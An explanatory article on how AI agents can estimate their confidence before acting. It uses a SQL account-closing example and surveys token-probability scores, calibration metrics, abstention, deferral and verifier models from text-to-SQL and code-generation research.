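# What an AI agent's confidence should be about before it acts

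## What can an agent be confident about when it is about to act?

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions through tools, such as running code or changing a database, and sees the results. Confidence estimation assigns a probability to something about the agent's work being right. Operators want that number so they can decide when to let the agent proceed alone. For example, they might let it act if it is at least 95% sure and have it ask a person otherwise. Such a rule must also specify what the agent should be 95% sure of. Even in a routine database job, the agent could be sure of five different things, and the probability can differ for each.

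Suppose that in December 2026 a shop asks its agent to close the accounts of customers who have not ordered this year. The shop keeps a table with one row per customer and a column for the date of the last order. The agent writes a command in SQL, the standard language for databases:

```sql
UPDATE accounts
SET status = 'closed'
WHERE last_order_date < '2026-01-01';
```

The database returns "UPDATE 1840", about the number of rows you would expect for a shop with nine thousand customers, and the agent reports that the job is done.

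Some customers registered but never bought anything, so their date field is empty ("null" in SQL). Comparing a date with null gives "unknown" rather than true or false, according to *Comparison Functions and Operators* in the manual for PostgreSQL, a widely used database system. An UPDATE changes only the rows for which the condition is true, according to the manual's *UPDATE* page, so those accounts stay open and no error appears.

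The other problem is a trigger, a function that the database runs automatically whenever a certain kind of change occurs. Years ago somebody installed one that e-mails customers when their account status changes. This is an ordinary use of triggers, and Microsoft's *CREATE TRIGGER (Transact-SQL)* page includes a sample that e-mails a staff member whenever the customer table changes. So the database has e-mailed every customer whose account the agent just closed, and nobody can recall those e-mails.

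### Five units of confidence

A unit of confidence is what a confidence score is about. The account job has five units, each with its own statement that may be true or false.

| Unit | Statement about the account job | True? | When someone can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Each piece of the query was a likely one to write next | Yes | Before the action |
| Output | The query matches the request | No | Before the action, by reading it |
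| Execution result | The query ran and changed a plausible number of rows | Yes | After the action, or earlier in a copy of the system |
| Task | Every account the shop wanted closed is closed | No | After the agent's last step |
| Effect on the world | The shop can accept everything that changed | No | After the action, sometimes long after; beforehand only in a copy |

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a probability for each one. These probabilities were presumably high here, since a date comparison after WHERE is very common in SQL. A correct query may well look more unusual. For example, the condition `(last_order_date >= '2026-01-01') IS NOT TRUE` selects both customers who last ordered before 2026 and those who have never ordered, because a missing date makes the comparison "unknown", which PostgreSQL also counts as "not true". Few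 programmers would write it that way.

The output is the whole query, taken as an answer to the request. Even a careful reader may be unsure whether the query matches the request. For example, a customer who registered last Tuesday and is still browsing has also "not ordered this year", but the shop may not want that account closed. Reading the SQL more closely won't resolve this, so somebody has to ask the shop.

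The count in the execution result, "UPDATE 1840", includes accounts that were already closed, because PostgreSQL counts matching rows even if their values did not change. If no rows had matched, PostgreSQL would have returned "UPDATE 0", which it does not treat as an error. The agent could have asked for a list of the changed rows, but that list would not include the customers it missed.

Task success has the most settled definition in research on agents, though papers differ on exactly what it covers. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) targets the chance that the whole attempt will succeed given everything so far, rather than the chance that the current step is right, because a long task usually has many valid routes and "the right step" is then poorly defined. In *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), the outcome being judged can be a final answer or a change the agent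 has made to its environment, and the second case fits the shop. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) evaluates customer-service agents and counts partial completion, skipped confirmations and actions nobody requested as failures.

Partial completion alone is enough for the account job to fail that strict standard. The e-mails are harder to classify because the trigger sent them, not the agent. If the agent had written the query correctly, including the never-customers, the output, the execution result and the task would all have been fine, but the effect on the world would have been worse because more people would have received the notice. This is why the effect on the world should be a separate unit from the task.

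An agent can forecast any of the five before it acts, but they differ in when anyone can check the forecast. A SELECT with the same condition partly checks the execution result in advance by counting the matching rows without changing them. Here it would have returned a reassuring 1,840 without revealing the trigger. Another option is to run the UPDATE inside a transaction (a group of changes that the database either keeps or discards together) and then discard it. According to PostgreSQL's *Overview of Trigger Behavior*, a trigger runs inside the same transaction as the command that set it off, so the database can roll back the changes both have made to its tables. It cannot roll back a message that has already been sent. Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, called actions that cannot be undone "real" and gave cash dispensers as an example. To see the e-mails in advance, the shop would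 need to run the UPDATE on a copy of the system that includes the trigger but has outgoing mail disconnected, and this test would miss the effects of anything the copy leaves out.

### Measuring a confidence score

For example, an agent might write ten queries for ten different requests, getting six right and four wrong. Two ways of scoring confidence give the following numbers.

| Query | Right? | Varying score | Constant score |
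|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 90% | 60% |
| 2 | Yes | 90% | 60% |
| 3 | Yes | 90% | 60% |
| 4 | Yes | 90% | 60% |
| 5 | No | 90% | 60% |
| 6 | Yes | 50% | 60% |
| 7 | Yes | 50% | 60% |
| 8 | No | 50% | 60% |
| 9 | No | 50% | 60% |
| 10 | No | 50% | 60% |

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and frequency: of the cases given 80%, 80% should turn out right. The usual measure of how far a score falls short is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the cases into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

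ECE = Σ (cases in bin ÷ all cases) × |share right − average confidence|

With the varying score, four of the five queries at 90% are right (80%), as are two of the five at 50% (40%). Both gaps are 10 points, so the ECE is 0.10. With the constant score, all ten queries fall in one bin at 60%, and six are right, so the ECE is zero.

The constant score is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which queries to run. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that this is true of any system that reports its average success rate every time. Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024), in *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*, guard against this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), where lower is better. The constant score gets 0.24 and the varying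 score gets 0.21, so the varying score ranks as better, as it should.

AUROC depends only on the order of the stated values. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right case scores above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The ten queries make 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of a right case and a wrong one. Under the varying score, the right case scores higher in 12 pairs, the two tie in 10, and the wrong case scores higher in 2. Counting ties as half gives 17 out of 24, or 0.71. The constant score ties in every pair, so its AUROC is 0.5.

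Once someone sets a threshold, coverage is the share of cases in which the system acts, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. If the agent runs only queries with a varying score of 90% or more, coverage is 50% and selective risk is 20%. With the constant score, the agent can only run every query, with 40% errors, or run none. Under the 95% rule, the agent never acts with either score, even though four of the queries at 90% were fine.

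The quality of the ranking determines which trade-offs between coverage and risk are available. An operator can choose one by reading the confidence number only if that number is calibrated. Someone who saw "90%" in the table and expected one error in ten would have got one in five.

All of these measures are unreliable on small samples. With only ten cases, a single query moves the selective risk by 20 points. Another problem is choosing the threshold after looking at the answers, as the example did. Richardson (2026), in *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?*, avoids this by choosing each threshold on one half of the questions and measuring coverage and risk on the other half. For ECE, the number and width of the bins can change which of two methods looks better. Lin and colleagues note that curves of risk against coverage leave out the consequences of an agent stopping halfway through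 a job, with some of the changes made and others not.

### Holding back and handing over

Abstention means giving no answer or taking no action when confidence is too low. Deferral means passing the decision to a person or another system. *Proxy Confidence* (2026) describes a deferral gate for tool calls that lets high-confidence calls go ahead and sends low-confidence calls to a human.

Abstaining and deferring have different results. If the agent abstains on the five queries at 50%, it completes four requests correctly, gets one wrong and leaves five undone. If it defers those five to a colleague who gets four in five right, the total rises to eight correct out of ten. If the colleague gets only two in five right, which is no better than the agent did on the same queries, deferring only adds delay. Research on "learning to defer" therefore takes the expert's error rate into account. The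 right threshold also depends on how much harm a wrong action would do.

A low confidence score also doesn't show what kind of help an agent needs. Lin and colleagues distinguish ambiguity in a request, which calls for a clarifying question, from missing knowledge of a fact, which calls for looking it up or deferring. The shop's agent had both problems. Only the shop could say whether last Tuesday's registration counts, but the agent could have found the trigger itself by querying the list of triggers that database systems commonly keep. The agent couldn't have worked out from a single score of, say, 70% that it needed to ask the shop about the registration and query the database for the trigger.

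### Where the evidence comes from

Most of the evidence on these scores comes from three families of benchmark. One family tests text-to-SQL, the task of turning a question in ordinary language into a database query. These benchmarks supply questions, databases and human-written reference queries, and a system's query counts as right if it returns the same result as the reference. The two standard collections are Spider (2018) and BIRD (2023). BIRD has 12,751 question-query pairs over 95 databases. *A Survey on Employing Large Language Models for Text-to-SQL Tasks* (2024) describes it as closer to real work than Spider, with dirty data and questions that need outside knowledge.

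The text-to-SQL benchmark BIRD is no longer very hard for the best systems. *Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?* (2023), the original BIRD paper, reported that its best baseline got 55.9% of the test questions right. In June 2026 Google's Gemini-SQL2 led with 80.04%, according to The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin*. The official BIRD leaderboard lists a score of 92.96% for data engineers and students.

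Code-generation benchmarks give a model a description of a function to write, a gap to fill or a bug to repair, and run the model's code against tests. Spiess and colleagues prefer tests to checking for an exact match with a reference solution because programs written differently can do the same thing.

Agent benchmarks put the model in a simulated setting with tools, often with a second model playing the customer, and usually score the attempt once, at the end. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 44 of these benchmarks and found only four that score every turn.

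The account job doesn't fit neatly into any one of these families. Spider and BIRD compare the results that queries return, but the shop wanted something changed. *BIRD-INTERACT* is closer to the account job because its 600 tasks include creating, updating and deleting data. Some of its requests are deliberately ambiguous, and executable tests check the outcome.

### A formal description

Lin and colleagues credit Oh and colleagues with the first general formulation of an agent's uncertainty. It breaks a run into actions A (a query, a tool call, or a question to the user), observations O (whatever comes back), and environment states E. Each state consists of the log of everything so far, which the agent sees in full, and the system's database, which it sees only through tool calls. In each turn, the model samples an action given the previous state and observation, a fixed rule h updates the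 state, and the environment returns a new observation. The whole sequence is called the trajectory.

Let U be a measure of uncertainty such as entropy, which is zero when only one outcome is possible and grows as the possibilities spread out. Entropy has the convenient property that the uncertainty of a sequence is the sum of the uncertainties of its parts, each given what came before. The total over T turns is then

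U(trajectory) = U(E₀, O₀) + Σ [ U(Aᵢ | Eᵢ₋₁, Oᵢ₋₁) + U(Oᵢ | Aᵢ, Eᵢ) ], summed over turns i = 1 to T.

In the shop example, the opening term covers the possible meanings of the request, the action terms cover the queries the agent might have written, and the observation terms cover the replies the database might have given. Most earlier work on language models dealt with one question and one answer. It kept only the action term U(A₁ | O₀) and left out any ambiguity in the question.

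The sum doesn't measure whether the agent's actions are correct. An agent that would write the same faulty UPDATE a hundred times out of a hundred has almost no action uncertainty. Oh and colleagues therefore add a requirement that trajectories with a higher reward (in most benchmarks, those that succeed) must have lower total uncertainty on average. Each way of estimating U has to be tested against this requirement.

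The trigger shows a different gap in the formula, which has no separate term for the agent's ignorance of what h includes. Because h is a fixed rule, the change of state adds nothing to the total, even though the agent doesn't know that the trigger is part of h. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that real systems can change at random and that they have simplified, but the trigger fires every time, so randomness isn't the problem here.

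## Do token probabilities show whether a query, program or tool call is right?

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and whatever it has already written. The software running the model then picks one token, often the most likely, and adds it to the text. Generating a query therefore produces a probability for each of its tokens with no extra computation, which makes these probabilities an obvious place to look for a confidence score.

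Write x for the prompt and y₁ … yₙ for the tokens of the query. The probability of token t is then

pₜ = P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

Each token's probability takes the earlier tokens into account, so multiplying all n probabilities gives the probability that the model would write this query if it sampled every token from its own probabilities. This is not the probability that the query is right, since a model can be very likely to write something wrong. Token probabilities help show whether a query is right only to the extent that the queries a model is likely to write also tend to be right, which researchers have to measure.

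### Turning forty numbers into one

Suppose a model writes a query of 40 tokens. It gives 39 of them a probability of 0.99 and one, a column name, 0.40, perhaps because the table has one column for the date of the last order and another for the date of the last delivery. There are four common ways to combine these probabilities.

| Method | Formula | Score of this query | Score if the column name were also at 0.99 |
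|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (p₁ + … + pₙ) ÷ n | 0.975 | 0.99 |
| Length-normalised product (geometric mean) | (p₁ × … × pₙ)^(1/n) | 0.968 | 0.99 |
| Product | p₁ × … × pₙ | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Minimum | smallest pₜ | 0.40 | 0.99 |

The mean barely changes, because 39 easy tokens outweigh the one that determines which data the query reads. Under the rule "act if at least 95% sure", an agent that used either the mean or the length-normalised product would run this query.

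The product and the minimum both drop sharply, but the product also falls with length. A query of 130 tokens, each at 0.99, also has a product of 0.27, although no token is doubtful. Normalising for length removes this effect, but it also removes nearly all of the sensitivity to the column name. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) proposes averaging only the K least likely tokens, as a compromise between the mean and the minimum. With K = 4, the example query scores 0.84.

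All of these scores can also be too low. SQL has two ways to write "not equal", `<>` and `!=`. Suppose the model gives one a probability of 0.50 and the other 0.48, so 98% of its probability is on the same meaning. Whichever it writes, the minimum is at most 0.50, and the product for an otherwise confident 40-token query falls from 0.67 to about 0.34. Scores that use the spread of probabilities at each position have the same fault. *Functional Entropy* (2026) defines a score that is 1 when the model puts all its probability on one token and 0 when it splits it evenly among the K likeliest. With K = 2, an even split between `<>` and `!=` scores 0, the same as an even split between two different columns.

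### From a score to a percentage

*Text-to-SQL Calibration* (Ramachandran and Sarawagi, 2024) compared the four formulas on 31 databases from Spider and BIRD. The product was best at ranking right queries above wrong ones. With probabilities from Llama 70B, an open model, its AUROC on Spider was 0.80, against 0.66 for the minimum, 0.60 for the mean and 0.58 for the length-normalised product. On BIRD its lead over the mean was smaller, with an AUROC of 0.75 against 0.71. Part of the product's advantage may come from the fact that it tends to give lower scores to longer queries, which tend to be harder.

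A product of 0.27 doesn't mean that 27% of such queries are right. To get a usable percentage, one takes some queries already marked right or wrong and fits a curve from the raw score to the share that were right. Platt scaling uses a curve with two adjustable numbers:

rescaled score = sigmoid(w₀ + w₁ × logit(s)), with logit(s) = ln(s ÷ (1 − s)) and sigmoid(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

With w₀ = 1.5 and w₁ = 0.5, for instance, a raw score of 0.27 becomes 0.73 and a raw score of 0.67 becomes 0.86. The curve keeps the queries in the same order, so the AUROC stays the same. In *Calibrating LLMs for Text-to-SQL Parsing by Leveraging Sub-clause Frequencies* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), Platt scaling cut the ECE for Llama 3.1 8B on Spider from 0.42 to 0.04, while the AUROC remained at 0.71.

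Ramachandran and Sarawagi also tested the rule an operator would actually use, which is to accept a query if its rescaled score is at least 0.9. They fitted the curve on some databases and applied it to others. The rule worked well on Spider, where 90.4% of the accepted queries were right, though it accepted only 41% of all the right queries. On BIRD, only 72.8% of the accepted queries were right, and the rule accepted only 2.8% of the right ones, so an operator would have sent nearly every query to a person.

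Fitting the curve on labelled queries from the same database raised the share of correct queries accepted to 57% on Spider and 9% on BIRD, but the accuracy of the accepted queries fell to 86.1% and 65.1%. Ramachandran and Sarawagi count this as an improvement because their combined measure went up, though it looks worse for an agent that acts without review.

### Scoring only the tokens that matter

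If commas and spelling variants distort the score, one remedy is to remove them before combining anything. Entezari Maleki, Pourreza and Rafiei (2026), in *Confidence Estimation for Text-to-SQL in Large Language Models*, do this with a "SQL-aware" score, which they compute as follows:

1. Drop tokens that cannot change the result, such as extra spaces, redundant brackets, the optional word INNER in INNER JOIN, and the AS that introduces a short name for a table.
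2. Fold letter case. At each position, add up the probabilities of `select` and `SELECT`, since SQL treats them alike.
3. Fold order where that is safe. `SELECT a, b` and `SELECT b, a` return the same columns, so the method adds the probabilities of the two versions.
4. Fold synonyms and equivalent expressions, such as `<>` with `!=` and `x = y` with `y = x`.
5. Combine what remains by taking either the product or the mean.

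One of their examples is the short, correct query `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM comments WHERE Score > 60`. The model gave the opening SELECT a probability of only 0.20, perhaps because it might have begun its reply another way. The mean over all tokens was 0.79, and the SQL-aware score was 0.999.

The table compares the SQL-aware score with the same calculation over all tokens. It uses the product for Spider and the mean for BIRD, the better choice for the SQL-aware score on each. Each cell gives AUROC, then ECE.

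| Model | Spider, all tokens | Spider, SQL-aware | BIRD, all tokens | BIRD, SQL-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.68 / 0.19 | 0.72 / 0.17 | 0.75 / 0.19 | 0.79 / 0.12 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B | 0.63 / 0.20 | 0.65 / 0.20 | 0.74 / 0.21 | 0.78 / 0.11 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.77 / 0.17 | 0.80 / 0.14 | 0.75 / 0.19 | 0.83 / 0.10 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.71 / 0.20 | 0.75 / 0.15 | 0.77 / 0.19 | 0.80 / 0.11 |

The gain is consistent but modest. To see where it came from, Entezari Maleki and colleagues switched off one step at a time for GPT-3.5 on BIRD. AUROC fell by 5.7% without token dropping, 3.8% without case folding, and only 0.5% without synonym folding. So the "not equal" problem does occur, but rarely, and most of the distortion comes from ordinary punctuation and keywords.

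The BIRD figures cover only queries that the researchers had first checked would run. Including the queries that fail to run lowers the SQL-aware AUROC from 0.79 to 0.68 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.78 to 0.64 for DeepSeek. Those queries are wrong by definition, and a database rejects them at once, yet the token probabilities for many of them must have been high.

Studies also disagree on whether the product or the mean of the token probabilities works better. Entezari Maleki and colleagues found the mean better on BIRD. They attribute this to BIRD's longer queries, which the product penalises too heavily. Ramachandran and Sarawagi found the product better on the same benchmark with other models. An operator would have to test both on queries from the database the agent will use.

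Some of the labels are doubtful too. In one of the paper's examples, the question is how many under-age patients had an examination between 1990 and 1993. The model's query requires the current year minus 1993 to be less than three, which has been impossible since 1996, so it can only return a count of zero. The query has a SQL-aware score of 0.98, and it is still labelled "right", presumably because the reference query also returned zero.

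All four models date from 2024 or earlier. The two whose queries Ramachandran and Sarawagi tested got 43.1% and 19.6% of BIRD right. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) lists Agentar-Scale-SQL's 81.67% as the strongest published result on BIRD's test set. The errors left in such a system probably include fewer wrong column names and more misreadings of the question, so an AUROC of 0.8 measured on the older models may not carry over.

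### Clauses, table names and tool arguments

Unlike a single score for a whole query, separate scores for its parts can show which parts are uncertain. Liu and colleagues divide a query into its clauses, such as SELECT, FROM and WHERE. For each question, they had the model produce 20 versions of the query, ten by random sampling and ten by a search for the most probable versions. They counted how many of the 20 contained each clause of the chosen query. This measures self-consistency, which is how much several sampled outputs for the same request agree, for each clause instead of for the whole query.

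In one example, the model selected a shipment number where the question called for an invoice number, though other clauses of the query were right. Only 15% of the versions contained the wrong SELECT clause. An agent that knew this could ask the user about that column.

Liu and colleagues calculated an overall percentage by extending Platt scaling to several inputs. The score is sigmoid(w₀ + w₁s₁ + … + wₘsₘ), where the s values are the clause frequencies and the query's own probability, and the weights come from about a thousand labelled queries. Compared with ordinary Platt scaling, this raised AUROC from 0.72 to 0.78 for T5-3B on Spider and from 0.67 to 0.72 for Llama 3.1 70B on BIRD. It roughly halved the ECE in both cases. The method needs twenty queries for every one the user asked for, and a wrong clause still gets a frequency of 100% if the model writes it all twenty times.

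Many text-to-SQL systems choose the relevant tables and columns before they write any SQL, a step called schema linking. In *Reliable Text-to-SQL with Adaptive Abstention*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) let the system abstain at this step. They first looked at the token probabilities of a model they had trained for schema linking. These were close to 1 whether the chosen table was right or wrong, so no threshold on them can separate right choices from wrong ones.

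They used the model's hidden states instead, which are the lists of numbers its layers compute before producing each token. They trained a small classifier for each layer to recognise the token at which the model first goes wrong. Conformal prediction then uses labelled examples to set the cut-off so that errors stay below a chosen rate, as long as new questions resemble those examples. With an error level of 10% for each layer, the guarantee for several layers combined is 80%.

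The method did better than its guarantee. The model picked exactly the right tables for 79.7% of BIRD questions when it had to answer all of them. When the system could abstain, it did so on about 32% of the questions and was right on 98.9% of the rest. The model would have chosen correctly in about two in five of the cases where the system abstained.

Chen and colleagues then had a person answer a question about the doubtful table or column whenever the system stopped. In a small trial, students who had never used SQL could do this almost as well as those who had, except on the hardest questions. With this help, a 7-billion-parameter model got 64.7% of BIRD queries right, compared with 55.8% for the best earlier method using the same model. But when the researchers gave the model exactly the right tables and columns, it got only 66.2% right. About a third of its queries were wrong for some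 other reason, so even complete certainty about the tables and columns would not show that a query is right.

In a tool call such as `refund(order_id=4471, amount=250)`, the format dictates the brackets and argument names once the model has chosen the function. Their probabilities will be close to 1, which raises any average even if the amount is wrong and the customer should have received 25. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) includes methods that pick out the tokens that carry meaning. It also groups sampled calls by their syntax tree, so that calls with the same structure and values count as agreeing even if their layout differs.

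### Program code

In most studies, token scores do worse on programs than on queries, as one would expect, because programs are usually longer and there are more ways to write the same thing. Spiess and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, Codex and CodeGen2, which are now outdated, on writing short functions from a description, completing lines in open-source Python projects, and repairing single-line bugs.

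Codex's probabilities were well calibrated for the next token, which its training had rewarded it for predicting, but much less so for whole lines of code. Among completed lines with a mean token probability above 90%, only 52% passed the tests.

Platt scaling brought the average ECE down from 0.32 to 0.03, which sounds like a solution. However, the fitted curve turns a score that carries no information into a constant score like the one in the ten-query example, with an ECE close to zero. Spiess and colleagues call this "bucket collapse". To detect it, they compare a score's Brier score B with the Brier score of a constant prediction:

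skill = (B of the constant − B) ÷ B of the constant.

The varying score in the ten-query example has a skill of 0.125. For comparison, they report that the German weather service regards 0.05 as the minimum for a good forecast.

After rescaling, the product of the token probabilities reached a skill of 0.15 for GPT-3.5 on one set of short functions. On line completion, the product and the mean had skills between 0.07 and 0.09, and on bug repair neither exceeded 0.05. Asking the models to state their confidence in their own code as a percentage gave a skill of 0.02 at most. Asking GPT-3.5 whether its code was right, and using the probability of "true" as the score, gave a skill of 0.14 on short functions and zero on line completion. Adding five similar completions and their outcomes to the prompt raised the skill on line completion to 0.15.

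The fitted curves worked poorly on kinds of task they weren't fitted on. A curve fitted on line completion lowered skill from 0.12 to −1.28 when applied to writing functions, which is far worse than a constant guess. An agent that moves between kinds of coding task would therefore need a separate curve for each.

Later work has tried to locate the uncertainty within a program, with mixed results. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) estimates confidence for individual tokens and reports skill above 0.05. These estimates could help a reviewer decide which line to read first.

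Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, report much less encouraging results for whole programs. They computed 17 scores for programs written by four open models on two benchmarks of short functions with extra tests. The best score varied across pairings of model and benchmark, but its AUROC was always between 0.60 and 0.70. One of their examples shows why a faulty program can score about as well as a correct one. The task was to compare every pair of elements in a list, which one program did, while another compared only neighbouring elements. The two had similar mean token probabilities because each line of the faulty program was an ordinary thing to write.

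Looking only at the least likely 10% of tokens helped little. For CodeLlama on one of the benchmarks of short functions, the average probability of these tokens was 0.70 in programs that passed and 0.65 in programs that failed. On BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 harder tasks that use outside software libraries, the average was higher in failing programs (0.73) than in passing ones (0.60).

This matters for a rule that acts only on the most confident outputs. On one set of short functions, the rule worked for CodeLlama, where 46% of all its programs passed, compared with 66% of the most confident tenth. On BigCodeBench, 6.5% of CodeLlama's programs and 8.2% of Qwen2.5-Coder's passed, but none of the most confident tenth did for either model.

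Rescaling the probabilities could not fix this. For CodeLlama on the short functions, Platt scaling improved the Brier score from 0.459 to 0.248, but the skill was only 0.001. Rathnasuriya and Yang also compared two models before and after instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. OpenCoder's mean token probability on failing programs rose from 0.87 to 0.92, with no clear change in AUROC. DeepSeek-Coder's also rose, but its AUROC improved from 0.44 to 0.57. An operator who tuned a threshold for one version of a model would have to check it again for the next.

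The four models have only 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the ranking might be better in the far stronger models that now write most code for AI agents. But bigger models don't always rank better, since in Liu and colleagues' tests on BIRD, Llama 70B's probabilities had a slightly lower AUROC than Llama 8B's. Rathnasuriya and Yang also found that the models' hidden states differed between passing and failing programs in ways the token probabilities did not reflect. They treat this finding as exploratory, but it is consistent with Chen and colleagues' success on tables and columns.

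In most of these studies, "right" means that the program passes its tests. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) points out that earlier work compared confidence with functional correctness and ignored security. A program can pass every test and still let an attacker read the customer table. A confidence score perfectly calibrated to the tests would rightly be high for such a program, but an operator should not take it as permission to deploy.

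### What the tokens leave out

A token probability depends only on the model and the text it is given. In the shop's case, the probability of writing `last_order_date < '2026-01-01'` is the same whether or not some customers have an empty date, unless the prompt shows this. Entezari Maleki and colleagues put three sample rows from each table into their prompts. If one customer in five had never ordered, three rows chosen at random would include none of those customers about half the time. The trigger that sends the e-mails would not appear in sample rows.

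*Tools in the Loop* (2025) models the uncertainty of the tool call, the tool's response and the final answer separately. However, it assumes that the uncertainty of the tool's response is already known. That may be reasonable for a classifier that reports its own probabilities, but the shop has no such figure for a database with a forgotten trigger.

Token probabilities also don't show what the user meant, although they sometimes give a hint. Chen and colleagues describe a BIRD question that asks for the race with the shortest first lap. "Race" could mean the race's name or its identification number. If the model divides its probability between the two columns, the low score reveals the ambiguity. But if it has learned always to prefer names, the score is close to 1 and hides the ambiguity. In both cases, only the user can say which column to return.

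Some providers do not expose token probabilities. Liu and colleagues used open models because closed ones such as GPT-4o did not give them the access they needed, although Entezari Maleki and colleagues did obtain probabilities from GPT-4o-mini. The SQL-aware score also needs the probabilities of the alternative tokens at every position, because folding uses them. A possible workaround is to score the finished query with an open model, much as Ramachandran and Sarawagi used Llama to score queries written by other models. The score then measures how likely the open model would have been to write the query, which may be a poor guide when the agent runs on a much stronger model.

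## Is a judgement of the whole output more reliable?

Token probabilities describe how a model wrote a query, one piece at a time. An operator can instead score the complete query. For the shop's UPDATE command, the operator could ask the agent how sure it is, have it write the command eight times and count how many copies match, or show the request and the command to a second model and ask whether the command is right.

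### Asking for a number

Stated confidence is a number, such as "95%", that the model writes in its reply. It takes almost no extra computation and works even with models whose providers hide token probabilities. But models tend to write a high number whatever they have produced.

In *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering*, Voss (2026) asked five models 2,000 questions about Wikipedia tables and had them give a percentage confidence for each answer. Average stated confidence ranged from 89% to 99.5%, but only 66% to 76% of the answers were right. GPT-4o was the most accurate model and also stated the highest confidence, but its AUROC was only 0.52, so its stated confidence was nearly useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash did much better, with an AUROC of 0.81.

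Rescaling doesn't solve this. For Llama 3.3 70B, it cut the calibration error from 0.32 to less than 0.05 but left the AUROC at 0.52. This is close to the result for the constant score in the ten-query example.

Confidence scores also tend to cluster near the top of the scale. In *More with Less* (2026), a model checked 999 translated scientific programs and gave a confidence score with each verdict. The median score was 0.95, and only 57 verdicts scored below 0.8. A person could easily review those 57, but this helps only if the mistaken verdicts are among them, and we can't tell that from the spread of the scores.

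### Comparing several attempts

Text self-consistency is the share of sampled outputs that belong to the largest group of identical outputs. If a model writes eight queries for one question and five are identical, the score is 5 ÷ 8 = 0.625. A looser version compares structure, so two queries built the same way count as matching even if their wording differs.

The score can be too low because there are many ways to write the same query. As with the clause frequencies, it can also be too high, because a model may make the same mistake every time.

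### Showing the output to a verifier

A verifier is a model that takes a request and a proposed output and estimates whether the output is right. It can be the same model that wrote the output, used in a fresh conversation, or a different model.

Richardson compared verifiers with the cheaper scores on 800 BIRD questions over eight databases. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote eight queries per question, and Richardson scored the one it wrote most often. 45.1% of these queries returned the same result as the reference query. Each verifier received the question, BIRD's hints, the database's tables and columns, and the query. The OpenAI verifiers answered YES or NO, and the probability of YES was the score. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a number from 0 to 100, because Anthropic doesn't provide token probabilities.

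| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Whether the query runs and returns rows | 0.500 |
| Similarity between the question and the tables and columns used | 0.553 |
| Agreement in structure among the eight queries | 0.619 |
| Mean log-probability of the tokens | 0.669 |
| Agreement in text among the eight queries | 0.675 |
| Verifier: GPT-4o-mini | 0.724 |
| Verifier: GPT-4o | 0.770 |
| Verifier: Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.776 |
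| GPT-4o and Claude combined | 0.822 |

Whether a query ran predicted its correctness no better than a coin toss, because wrong queries often run and return rows too. The shop's UPDATE also ran without an error. Agreement between the results of the eight queries, which is also evidence from running code, scored 0.613. Token probabilities and text agreement did not differ meaningfully, but all three single verifiers clearly beat both.

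Richardson's explanation is that the errors were mostly in the logic of the queries, which a verifier can check. GPT-4o-mini usually found the right tables, and joining more of them barely affected its accuracy. It got 28% of the questions that needed arithmetic right, compared with 49% of the others. On the arithmetic questions, GPT-4o as a verifier had an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.72 for text agreement. The verifier's lead was even larger on queries with simple logic (0.76 against 0.64), where the eight attempts often agreed on the same wrong query. It did worse than agreement only on queries that grouped rows, though there were just 69 of those.

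Voss found the opposite ranking on table questions. Asking a model whether its own answer was correct did worse than comparing its answers over several attempts. On the harder of Voss's two benchmarks, self-assessment had AUROCs between 0.42 and 0.77, while comparing answers had AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.86. A likely reason for the different rankings is that a verifier can check the steps in a query, such as whether it divides by the right total, but can't see how a model arrived at an answer like "37". Self-assessment alone can't explain the difference, because GPT-4o-mini also judged its own queries in Richardson's test and still beat agreement.

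### What the verifier doesn't know

Richardson also varied what the verifier received. With only the question and the query, its AUROC was 0.692. Adding the list of tables and columns barely changed it (0.688), while adding BIRD's hints raised it to 0.724. It therefore seems that the verifier mainly checks whether the query makes sense as an answer to the question and makes little use of database information.

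A good verifier might well detect that the shop's command skips customers with an empty date, because this is a familiar SQL mistake. But it couldn't find the trigger that sends the e-mails, since a list of tables and columns doesn't include triggers.

*Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026) gives an illustrative example of a similar gap. Somebody asks how many sites in one state hold a certain chemical. A sensible query counts the rows whose location column names that state and returns 2, but the true answer is 213. The organisation stopped filling in that column years ago and now puts the state at the start of each site's code. A verifier that saw only the column names would have no reason to reject the query.

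A verifier's reliability also depends on its strength. When GPT-4o-mini checked queries by the stronger GPT-4.1-mini, its AUROC was 0.677, only slightly above the 0.641 for text agreement. Richardson concludes that a verifier should be at least as strong as the model it checks. An operator whose agent already runs on the best model available can meet this condition only by using that model, or an equally strong one, as the verifier.

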